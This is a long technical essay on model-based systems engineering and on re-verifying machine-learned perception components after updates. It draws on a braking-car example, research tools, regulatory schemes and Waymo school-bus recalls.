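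Engineers get this benefit only if they put values and formulas into the model. In SysML's first version, a requirement is usually a box containing a sentence. *Contractual Safety of Model-Based Requirements* (Salado and Shadab, 2022) argues that this is hardly better than a text document, because the sentence is just as vague. For example, a solver cannot evaluate "The camera shall detect vehicles in good time" because it contains no value or formula.

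### The braking car from first needs to the road

The table shows what each phase could contribute for the braking car. The breaks are invented but ordinary mistakes.

| Phase | Artifact | Evidence it can yield | Link to the next phase | How the link typically breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs and operating domain | Uses, speeds, roads and weather, with the share of each | Traffic and weather records that support the shares | Each condition becomes a case in the hazard analysis | Analysts consider hard braking only on dry roads |
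| Hazard analysis | Hazards, their severity and the resulting safety requirements | A calculation that a reviewer can repeat | Each requirement goes to a component | "Perception" gets a requirement that neither the camera team nor the radar team takes on |
| Architecture | Components, interfaces, contracts and time limits | A proof that the contracts together meet the requirement | The camera's contract becomes the target for data and training | The contract limits the error in each approach, but the team trains for a low average error |
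| Data and training | Datasets, labelling guide, weights, training record | Image counts for each condition, label checks | The final weights go to the testers | The team retrains the network while the testers still have the old weights |
| Component verification | Test reports, proofs, error bounds | A failure rate or error bound for stated conditions | The bound becomes an assumption in the closed-loop analysis | The bound comes from a development computer, not the car's chip |
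| Integration | Simulated and track runs of the whole car | A failure rate for a stated scenario distribution | The assumptions become monitors in the car | Engineers adjust a threshold at the track and leave the old value in the model |
| Operation | Monitor logs, incident reports | How often each assumption fails on real roads | Findings go back to the operating domain and hazard list | A log gives a fault code but not the assumption that failed |

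MBSE should help most in the first three phases, because both of the items being linked can be in the system model. Software can then list every weather condition that isn't linked to a hazard, or every requirement that isn't linked to a component. From the training phase onwards, one of the two items is usually a file of images or weights, or the car itself. The system model can store the file's hash and the number of night-time images that the plan calls for, but somebody still has to check the images themselves.

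Links also break between different kinds of analysis. In *Integrated Rigorous Analysis in Cyber-Physical Systems Engineering*, a report on a 2023 seminar, Abraham, Hallerstede and colleagues observe that engineers build separate models for the concept, the comparison of options, the preliminary design and the detailed design. Each model has its own specialised tools, and engineers do not systematically use its results in the others. The reasoning that connects separate results can also become complicated enough to contain mistakes.

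In *Reasonable Experiments in Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Cederbladh, Cleophas and colleagues (2025) studied the design of batteries for earth-moving machines, where an earlier experiment rarely matches the new conditions exactly. To help engineers reuse test results, their software records the question, set-up and result of each experiment, along with rules for deciding when an old answer covers a new question. For instance, if a train stops within a certain distance from one speed, it will also do so from a lower speed when everything else is the same.

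Such rules need checking too. The simplified train formula that Cederbladh and colleagues print uses a force where it needs an acceleration, and it wrongly gives a heavier train a shorter stopping distance. With a braking force of 100 kilonewtons on level track, and ignoring friction, a 100-tonne train stops from 20 metres per second in 200 metres, while a 200-tonne train needs 400. Software that applied the printed formula could approve a loaded train based on a test with an empty one.

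### The French method: modelling the engineers' work

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for critical systems, takes the unusual approach of using MBSE to model the engineering process instead of the product. Awadid, Robert and Langlois describe this model in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*. They argue that systems engineers have detailed standards for their work, while machine-learning engineers come from a separate culture and have no step-by-step guide for building a critical system.

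The programme adapted the Arcadia method and its modelling tool, Capella. The model represents each activity, the role responsible for it and what passes from one activity to the next. An engineer can start from the whole development cycle, open "evaluate the trained model", then "evaluate robustness", and reach the individual tests and the tools for running them. Under this method, engineers evaluate robustness by first running tests with altered images. They attempt formal proof only if those tests go well, because proof takes more resources.

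The wider cycle follows the V shape used in systems engineering, with specification down one side and testing up the other. The learned part goes through two Vs, forming a W, as described in *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from Thales, a defence and aerospace company that helped found the programme. In the first V, engineers specify the learned part, prepare the data, and train and test the network on development computers. They define its operating domain by taking conditions from the system's specification and comparing them with those found in the data. In the second V, they move the finished network to the hardware in the vehicle.

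Engineers repeat the earlier tests there and add others for speed, memory and power use. These tests address the break between component verification and integration shown in the table. If the braking car's camera network takes 60 milliseconds longer on the car's chip, the car travels another 2.2 metres at 130 km/h before it gets the reading. That exceeds the whole 2-metre allowance for sensor error, even though every output is unchanged.

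By 2024, Awadid and colleagues had not covered every step of the cycle. The programme had tried each method on a separate case but had not tried a sequence of methods on the same case, so the model was still an untested plan for linking the phases.

### IDDMBSE: a data-driven loop at every step

*IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026), short for Integrated Data-Driven and Model-Based Systems Engineering, starts from the conventional V and models the product itself. Engineers gather the available information, model the system's structure and behaviour, decide which parts carry out which behaviour, allocate the requirements, compare design options, and verify and validate the result. To each step, IDDMBSE adds a loop that collects data wherever calculation leaves a requirement in doubt.

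The reason is that trustworthy simulations and field trials are scarce. For the braking car, a calculation is enough to reject a radar with a range of 80 metres, so the engineers should save their simulation time for what they can't calculate, such as whether the camera system recognises a motorcycle in rain. Baras and colleagues also put the robot's perception, planning and control software into the SysML model as components with their own properties, whereas industry usually attaches the learned parts as black boxes.

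They built three tools around the shared model:

- PERFECT connects the model to simulations. An engineer marks each block with the program that implements it in ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. PERFECT generates the settings, distributes the runs over several computers and writes the results back into the model. It stores a sensor's properties, such as range and cost, separately from the code that runs it, so a change of software framework leaves the SysML model alone.
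- TRADES-X compares designs. It first uses formulas to keep only designs that no other design beats on every measure. It then has PERFECT simulate a small number of these and ranks them by a combined score.
- VERITAS checks the chosen design in three ways. It translates SysML diagrams into timed automata, which the model checker UPPAAL can search for violations. It estimates failure rates from PERFECT's simulations where no formal model is practical. It also generates monitors from temporal-logic formulas, for use while the robot runs.

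#### The ground-robot studies

Baras and colleagues applied the tools to a ground robot. Thirteen yes-or-no choices about its sensors gave 2¹³, or 8,192, possible sensor sets. TRADES-X cut these to 92 by calculation, PERFECT simulated seven, and the final ranking produced one recommendation.

A second study tested a path planner that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes instead of minimising the average path length. Over 50 runs, with four levels of noise and three of caution, it produced shorter worst-case paths and markedly fewer failures than a standard planner, but needed somewhat more computing time.

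For the learned detector, the team used conformal prediction, described earlier as a way to bound a camera's error. It enlarges the box around each detected obstacle, and the planner avoids the larger box. The method's guarantee needs calibration data from situations the robot's own actions will create, and PERFECT can generate this data by running perception and planning together in varied light and terrain. In TRADES-X, the level of the guarantee is a design choice, because stronger guarantees require larger boxes, which could leave the robot with no clear path.

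The last study traces requirements from a three-robot team's task to the result. The engineers divided the task into a mission for each robot and wrote each mission as a formula specifying places to reach and avoid. A solver planned paths that satisfied the formulas. VERITAS then scored the paths the robots actually took for robustness, which is positive if the robot satisfied its formula and negative if it did not. The three robots scored 0.199, −0.04 and 0.999, so the second narrowly failed a mission that its plan had satisfied. VERITAS recorded the failure beside that robot in the SysML model.

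#### What the studies leave open

The three-robot result is the best argument for the method, because a team that stopped at the plan would have missed the violation. But Baras and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the positive scores "certify" the other two robots. They report one score for each robot, and one success in one run shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the robot succeeds in at least 5 per cent of such runs.

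Cutting 8,192 sensor sets to seven avoided a great deal of simulation, but the reduction came from calculating before simulating, which engineers can do without SysML. It also depends on the accuracy of the formulas that discarded the other sets. The team could check this by simulating a random sample of the rejected sets. If none of 59 beat the recommended set, the team could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the rejected sets are better, though that could still be about 400 sets.

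Baras and colleagues also built the tools they used, chose the tasks and judged the results. No second team did the same work with documents instead of models, and the studies give no figures for hours saved or errors caught earlier. The studies show that the parts can work together on one robot, mostly in simulation.

### What SysML version 2 changes

Baras and colleagues name SysML's first version as their main limitation. PERFECT has to reach the model through a commercial tool's graphical interface and a bridge to other software, a connection they call brittle. They plan to move to version 2, whose final adoption OMG announced in July 2025 (*Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification*). Version 2 has a text form as well as diagrams, and a standard programming interface that lets other software query and change a model.

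In the text form, the braking car's detection requirement could read:

```
requirement detectInTime {
    subject car : BrakingCar;
    require constraint {
        car.detectionRange >= car.stoppingDistance + car.margin
    }
}
```

Software can evaluate this condition, unlike a sentence in a box. Engineers can keep the text under version control, as programmers do with code, and see which line changed and when. Baras and colleagues also want to let AI agents carry out design steps through the programming interface, so that each change leaves a record.

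SysML version 2 is built on a smaller language called KerML, which *SysML Version 2 Final Stretch* (2022), a presentation on the draft, describes as a minimal and formal foundation. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, says the new version uses a more precise modelling technique developed by NIST researchers. Verification needs this precision because a tool that turns a diagram into a proof obligation requires the diagram to have an exact meaning. If two tools interpret the same arrow differently, one may prove the car safe while the other does not.

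Engineers can still write vague requirements in the new language, and a clear condition can still contain the wrong margin. Few people have long experience with the language, and OMG (2026) launched its certification programme for practitioners only in June 2026.

### Measured and perceived benefits

MBSE has been around for decades, but there is surprisingly little good evidence on whether it saves effort or catches errors early. *Value and benefits of model-based systems engineering (MBSE)* (2021), a review of journal and conference papers, sorted claimed benefits by the evidence behind them. Two thirds rested only on perception, meaning the writers gave no evidence for them. Others rested on informal observation or references to other work, and only two papers reported measurements.

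The review found the evidence inconclusive, so MBSE may still help. In the same year, SERC, a US university research centre, took a more hopeful view. Its *Application of Digital Engineering Measures* (2021) maintained that the benefits are measurable but conceded that few concrete measurements existed.

#### The submarine programme

The best field evidence comes from the combat systems of US Navy submarines. *MBSE delivers significant return on investment in evolutionary development of complex SoS* (Rogers and Mitchell, 2021) compared document-based and model-based work on a programme with over ten million lines of code, ten variants and thousands of change requests for its annual updates. It found that the model-based process produced better engineering products at a significantly lower cost per change and reduced the cost of later integration.

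OMG's *Model-Based Systems Engineering Achieves a Positive Return on Investment* gives more figures for the same programme. After changing to SysML, the team produced about 30 per cent more baselines (agreed versions of the whole system) a month. These baselines covered 60 per cent more subsystems and variants, and funding stayed constant.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of SysML from everything else that improved. *Submarine Warfare Federated Tactical Systems*, an entry in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, reports that the programme also automated tests and refined its tools for managing changes, and that every major improvement brought benefits. SEBoK also reports that in 2013 the team developed one baseline by the old and new methods in parallel. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as a working programme is likely to get, but it covers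 only one baseline. The published gains concern change requests and interfaces, and do not show how well the method handles datasets or trained weights.

#### Two experiments

Barrett, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2021) tested a task much like an auditor's, deciding whether an imaginary drone met its requirements. They randomly assigned participants to receive the requirements in a document or a model, and the system's description in documents or SysML, then measured time and accuracy. The requirements model made no statistically significant difference. The SysML description improved novices' reviews but had no significant effect on those of experienced participants. An experiment of this kind could have missed a small effect, but the result gives little reason to expect that an experienced auditor will catch more errors because a package comes as a model.

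Salado and Shadab studied the first phase instead. They asked pairs of students to write requirements for a satellite that detects wildfires. Half the pairs wrote in text, and half used a strict form of SysML that describes only what crosses the system's boundary. Excluding one pair that had not followed its training, only 130 of the text group's 622 requirements were adequate. The others prescribed a design, depended on some other system, or did not concern the satellite. The model group did better on these three measures and on completeness, and the journal version, *A comparative experiment between textual requirements and model-based requirements* (2024), reports an advantage on all four.

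The experiment favoured the model group in several ways. Eleven text pairs finished but only nine model pairs did, and three of the students who left said they found the method hard to understand. The two researchers who scored the requirements knew which method each pair had used. They had planned a statistical comparison but made a qualitative one in their 2022 report, because they had trouble processing the model group's work. The strict notation also leaves little room for prescribing a design, so a low count of that error partly shows that the students followed the notation. Preventing such a common mistake may still be a good reason to use the notation.

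Salado and Shadab also planned to have people produce designs from the requirements and check them, but the pandemic prevented this. The experiment therefore found fewer faulty requirements but did not test whether the resulting satellites would have had fewer faults.

#### A projected saving

Model-based systems engineering is part of digital engineering, the wider practice of working from shared models and data throughout a system's life. *What is the Return on Investment of Digital Engineering for Complex Systems* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) studies a US Navy team that plans design changes to equipment already in service. It traces the team's delays to copying information by hand, incomplete requirements, outdated records of what was installed, and a lack of models of the equipment in operation.

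In a simulation comparing the present process with an imagined digital one, the median project took 50.1 per cent less time in the digital version, with reductions from about 14 to 89 per cent depending on the type of task. These figures depend on assumptions about the speed of a process the Navy team has not adopted. They are useful for deciding where to try digital engineering first, but they are not measured reductions.

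There is moderate evidence that MBSE saves effort on one large, constantly changing programme. The evidence that it catches errors earlier is weaker and comes mainly from students writing requirements.

### Whether a model produces evidence or only stores it

Sceptics object that a SysML model only organises evidence produced elsewhere. A box labelled "camera error under 2 metres" with a link to a test report, they argue, adds nothing to what the report shows. Their more serious objection is that the model stops matching the car. If an engineer adjusts a braking threshold at the test track and nobody updates the model, every later analysis uses the old threshold.

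Drift is more likely when most engineers work outside the model. According to *CUBES Phase A design overview* (2022), the designers of a spectrograph for the Very Large Telescope kept their SysML model within the systems team and exchanged Excel files with everyone else, to avoid imposing a method that might look bureaucratic. Synchronising the files brings their data into the model, which remains the only authoritative source. This compromise is sensible, but it works only as long as people synchronise the files.

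A model can also differ from the built system even when neither has changed. In *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Muzy (2026) points out that a proof about a model assumes an order and timing of events that the real hardware may not follow. In the braking car's model, each camera reading might arrive just before the controller runs. On a busy data network it sometimes arrives just after, so the controller uses the previous reading, which is a tenth of a second old. At 130 km/h the car moves 3.6 metres in that time. Muzy wants engineers to write down these assumptions, measure whether they hold on the real system, and rely on the proof only while they do. The proposal is conceptual, with no tool or experiment.

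Advocates reply that the objection applies to drawings, not to models that software can execute. VERITAS generates monitors and proof obligations, and PERFECT turns a SysML design into simulation runs. Abraham and colleagues describe researchers who modelled part of a lung ventilator, refined the model with a proof at each step, and generated working C++ code from it. When code is generated from the model, a change to the model also changes the code, so the two are less likely to diverge. However, the researchers did this after the ventilator was certified. The original team had lacked the time and skills for formal methods.

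A model can generate useful tests, but they provide evidence only when they are run on something other than the model. They also inherit the model's mistakes. If the model assumes a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared on wet roads, a simulator that uses the same number will show the car stopping in time even if real cars brake less sharply. Measured values therefore have to be fed back into the model. If the logs of cars in service show 5.2 instead of 6, the stopping distance at 130 km/h is 133 metres instead of 116. Software that compares the logs with the model every night could raise an alarm the next morning. A model is a useful part of the evidence when it is checked against measurements in this way, but adds little otherwise.

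### A comparison that would settle it

A convincing experiment would randomly assign professional teams to three groups and have every team develop the same braking system from the same brief, including a learned component that processes camera images. The first group would use documents with a good traceability tool, the second would use a SysML model as a record, and the third would use a model that generates tests, monitors and proof obligations.

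The organisers would plant about 20 faults in the teams' material, such as a missing weather condition, distances measured from the wrong point, or a supplier's report on outdated weights. Halfway through, they would also change a requirement. They would record the phase in which each team found each fault, which faults survived to the end, and all hours worked, including those spent learning SysML. *Towards Developing Metrics to Evaluate Digital Engineering* (Henderson, McDermott and colleagues, 2023) proposes measures of this sort, such as defects and rework. Outsiders who did not know the groups would test the finished systems.

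The number of teams per group depends on how much teams vary. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it is roughly

*n* ≈ 16(σ/*d*)²

where σ is the standard deviation between teams and *d* the difference to detect. If the share of faults that a team finds before integration varies by 15 percentage points, nine teams per group are enough to detect a difference of 20 points. Detecting 10 points takes 36 teams per group, or 108 in all, which no single company would pay for. The smaller version, with 27 teams, is within reach of a government research programme. If the second group did no better than the first but the third did, companies should spend their money on generating tests and not on drawing models.

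## What has to be verified again when something changes

Engineers keep retraining networks, switching suppliers and fixing faults after they have verified a car. Repeating every test after each change would be slow and expensive. Advocates of contracts and advocates of a chain of trust both promise that most of the old evidence can still be used.

### When the old argument still stands

Suppose the camera's contract has the assumption *A* and the guarantee *G*. The argument for the whole car requires the contract to hold with probability at least *p* on a certain scenario distribution. Engineers can install a new camera network and keep the rest of the argument if, on that same distribution,

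P(*A* fails or *G* holds) ≥ *p*

with the same confidence as before. The argument for the car used no other fact about the old network, so replacing that network cannot invalidate it.

The new network needs its own tests on data that its developers have not seen. Each update is another chance for an inadequate network to pass by luck, as in the earlier example of a developer who tried 20 networks. To keep the total risk over ten updates at 5 per cent, the testers need 99.5 per cent confidence for each one. Showing a 99 per cent success rate then takes 528 tests without a failure instead of 299.

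Evidence about pairs of components also lapses. If the argument relies on the camera and laser rarely failing together, engineers have to measure that again, even if the new camera network meets its own contract.

### Higher accuracy, more dangerous errors

Suppose it rains in a tenth of all cases, and retraining improves the camera network in clear weather but makes it worse in rain.

| | Old network | New network |
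|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in clear weather | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy in rain | 95% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Errors in clear weather, per 100,000 cases | 1,530 | 540 |
| Errors in rain, per 100,000 cases | 500 | 1,000 |

Both networks meet a contract that requires 97.5 per cent accuracy overall, but only the old network meets a contract that requires 94 per cent in rain.

The contract on rain is the right one for the braking car because the update mostly removes clear-weather errors that the median would have masked, and it doubles the errors in the weather where the car needs its camera.

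A test on 1,000 random cases could easily miss this drop in accuracy in rain. About 100 of the cases would be in rain, and the old network would get about five of those wrong and the new one about ten, a difference that chance could explain. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the testers need about 430 rain cases for each network. They can pick those cases deliberately or draw about 4,300 cases at random to get them.

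### A new network that the planner cannot use

Retraining a network can also make the software that depends on it fail, even when the network's accuracy hardly changes. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained the perception network of a simulated car twice on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The two networks mapped the car's surroundings about equally well, scoring 0.593 and 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the driving software had learned to use the first network's latent vectors. When the researchers connected it to the second network, its driving score fell from 98.6 to 34.9 out of 100.

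A small adapter that translates the new vectors into the old ones raised the score to 98.5. In a harder case where the sensors had also changed, it restored the score to 91.2. Fitting the adapter took 0.91 hours, while retraining the driving software took 22.18 hours.

These figures come from one manoeuvre, a right turn into dense traffic, and they measure training effort, not verification effort. The interface still consists of latent vectors, so engineers would have to retest the whole car with the adapter in place.

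### Tracing the effects of a change

Change-impact analysis uses traceability links to decide which evidence to renew:

1. Software marks the changed artifact, such as the camera's weights.
2. It follows the links forward and marks everything that engineers derived from that artifact or tested with it. For the weights, this includes the rounded version on the car's chip, the test report, the error bound and the closed-loop analysis.
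3. Engineers renew the component's own evidence and check its contract. If the camera's error still stays under 2 metres as often as before, they can remove the marks from everything that relied only on that limit.
4. They repeat whatever is still marked.

Without contracts, nothing stops step 3 before it has marked every claim about the car. The table shows how the result depends on the change.

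| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained camera network | Camera tests, with separate results for rain; joint failures with other sensors | Controller's proof, brake tests |
| New brake pads | Brake tests, trigger distance if braking is weaker | Camera tests |
| Camera mounted further back | Camera tests, conversion to distance from the bumper | Controller's proof, brake tests |
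| Sales in a rainier region | Every average over all weather | Separate results for rain and clear weather, if the rain is similar |
| Wheelchair users added to the requirement | Labelling guide, labels, network, detection tests | Brake tests |

The links have to record exact versions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, give the example of an AI agent that redesigns a battery's cooling plate with twelve channels instead of eight. If the simulation still reads the old shape, it can finish normally and produce a well-formed report about the wrong plate. They propose tying each result to the versions of its inputs and reassessing it as valid, invalid or unresolved whenever an input changes. They have tested parts of this scheme in prototypes.

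### The Waymo update and the school buses

Engineers can follow only the links that somebody has recorded. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an update to Waymo's driverless cars that affected a feature it was not meant to change. The long-standing feature moved cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

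The old feature was safe only if another module's predictions never made a correctly stopped car appear to be in the way, and the update broke that assumption. Better predictions on average would not have prevented this. A contract between the two modules, or a closed-loop test with a stopped school bus, could have exposed the problem.

The new release was in wide use by mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that their cars were passing school buses more often. They installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and the company later recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

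The incidents continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Meeting the requirement to stay stopped therefore also depends on a person's answer, which correcting the yielding software does not cover.

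In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had solved the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the correction. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

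### Reusing proofs about a network

When a component that has a proof changes, engineers can try to reuse work from that proof. For example, the earlier proof about the tiny network split the problem by whether the neuron h₂ was active. The same split will probably still work after a small change to the weights.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that records all the splits in the old proof, discards those that helped little and starts the new proof from the rest. IVAN recalculates every bound with the new weights, so a bad starting point wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

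Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. On one query, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

The speedup shrinks as the change grows. When Ugare and colleagues altered the weights at random by 2 per cent, verification of five image networks was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting afresh. At 10 per cent, it was slower for four of the five. They say that even the 2 per cent change is larger overall than the change fine-tuning typically causes, but they measured only rounding and random changes. The results therefore apply most directly to moving a network onto the car's chip.

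Sometimes engineers need to verify a new question about the same network, for instance because they want to cover a wider range of inputs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times from reusing facts proved for earlier questions. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), Das, Ugare and colleagues tested a related method and found that it ranged from 1.91 times as fast to 14 per cent slower. Their own tool first tries about 200 sample questions and switches reuse off if it is unlikely to help.

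#### Approving a range of weights in advance

Engineers can also prove a property for a whole range of weights before anyone retrains the network. The tiny network adds the outputs of its two neurons, and the sum h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 0.6. Suppose retraining may change only the weights in that sum, giving *a*h₁ + *b*h₂. If *a* and *b* both stay between 0 and 1.16, the output cannot exceed 1.16 × 0.6 = 0.696, so the limit of 0.7 still holds. After each update, an auditor only has to check that *a* and *b* are still in that range.

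In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do this for larger networks. They search for a large region of weights in which every network meets a specification, and move any update that falls outside it to the nearest point inside. In their experiments, the specification is accuracy on an earlier task. A specification of at least 94 per cent accuracy in rain would exclude the harmful update in the example, whatever new images the developers used, but one of 97.5 per cent accuracy overall would not.

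Finding the largest such region is intractable, so the method uses a smaller one, which may leave the network too little room to learn. The tests covered handwritten digits, small photographs and text, but not driving. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) describes a related method that attaches a certificate to each proved property and penalises training that moves the weights beyond what the certificates allow.

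### When the world changes

Evidence can become invalid even if nobody changes the software. If the share of rain rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the old network's overall accuracy falls from 98.0 to 97.3 per cent, which no longer meets the 97.5 per cent contract. The new network's accuracy falls to 96.6 per cent. Once rain exceeds about 18 per cent of cases, the new network, which had looked like an improvement, is less accurate than the old one even on average. This shift does not affect the contract on rain, provided the kind of rain stays the same.

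Li and colleagues give a general rule in their survey of assumptions. If a model has a guarantee and all the assumptions connecting it to the real system hold, the real system has that guarantee too. One such assumption is that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images, and software can check this while the car drives.

Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a monitor of this kind for a simulated emergency braking system. They trained its camera network only in light rain, with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. A second network learned to reconstruct images from the same conditions. The monitor works as follows:

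1. The second network produces several reconstructions of each new image.
2. The monitor measures the error of each one and calculates the share of known images with an error at least as large.
3. If many of these shares are very small, the new image probably comes from different conditions.
4. The monitor adds up this evidence over successive images and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

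Karsai and colleagues report short delays and few false alarms when the simulated weather changed. An alarm means the test results may no longer apply, though the distance reading may still be correct. The car can then switch to its safe controller while the developer investigates.

A monitor in one car cannot detect that rain has become more common, because each rainy drive looks normal. Detecting the change requires records from the whole fleet. Suppose an assurance case includes the claim that the camera's assumption fails at most once in 1,000 hours, and the fleet records 12 failures in 4,000 hours. If the claim were true and failures were independent, the chance of 12 or more failures in that time would be below one in 1,000. In a dynamic assurance case, software would mark the claim as doubtful and follow the links to every conclusion that depends on it.

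Some field data, such as records of how often it rains, remain valid after an update because they describe the world and apply to any network. A count of the old network's errors is only weak evidence about the new one. Zheng and colleagues want contracts to have versions that change with the model, the training data, the operational design domain and the evidence from operation, but they still list certification over a system's whole life as a research challenge.

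When an assumption fails, a company can narrow the conditions in which its cars drive while it works on new software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps before it had a final remedy, and it restricted motorway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones on motorways.

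When a company narrows the operating conditions, a proof still holds because it covers every remaining case, but a failure rate can rise. If a car fails in 1 per cent of situations and the company excludes half of those situations, all the failures may be in the remaining half, where the rate would be 2 per cent.

### How regulators handle updates

UN Regulation No. 156, on vehicle software updates, has been in force since January 2021, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing updates. For each update, they must identify which other systems depend on the changed one, and record whether the update affects safety or anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it affects the approval, they must return to the approval authority before releasing it. The regulation makes a form of change-impact analysis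 compulsory, but it does not specify how much testing an update to a neural network needs.

The United States does not apply this regulation. Carmakers there can install updates without prior approval, and NHTSA can act afterwards through recalls, as it did over the school buses.

Since December 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve changes to a medical device in advance by authorising a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan may need one.

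The scheme does not cover cars, but it would suit the braking car's camera. Its value would depend on the acceptance test in the plan. If the plan had required only higher overall accuracy, the harmful update would have been approved before anyone trained it.

### Data that would show whether the savings are real

The speed-ups for proofs concern one step, on small networks. To know what contracts save overall, a company needs the share of updates, *s*, that pass the contract check. If *F* is the cost of verifying the whole car again and *c* the cost of impact analysis and component tests, the average cost of an update is

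*c* + (1 − *s*)*F*

Suppose *F* is 1,000 hours and *c* is 200. If 80 per cent of updates pass, the average update takes 400 hours, a saving of 60 per cent. If only 20 per cent pass, the average is 1,000 hours and the company saves nothing. Writing and maintaining the contracts and links takes additional hours.

The company also needs to know how often the cheaper method misses faults. It could pick updates at random, verify the whole car again for each one, and count the faults that the impact analysis gave no reason to look for. If it found none in 59 updates, it could be 95 per cent confident that the method misses faults in fewer than 5 per cent of updates. With a release every two weeks, this would take more than two years even if the company checked every update. Several manufacturers could reach 59 sooner by pooling their results, and those covered by Regulation No. 156 already have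 to keep records of their updates.
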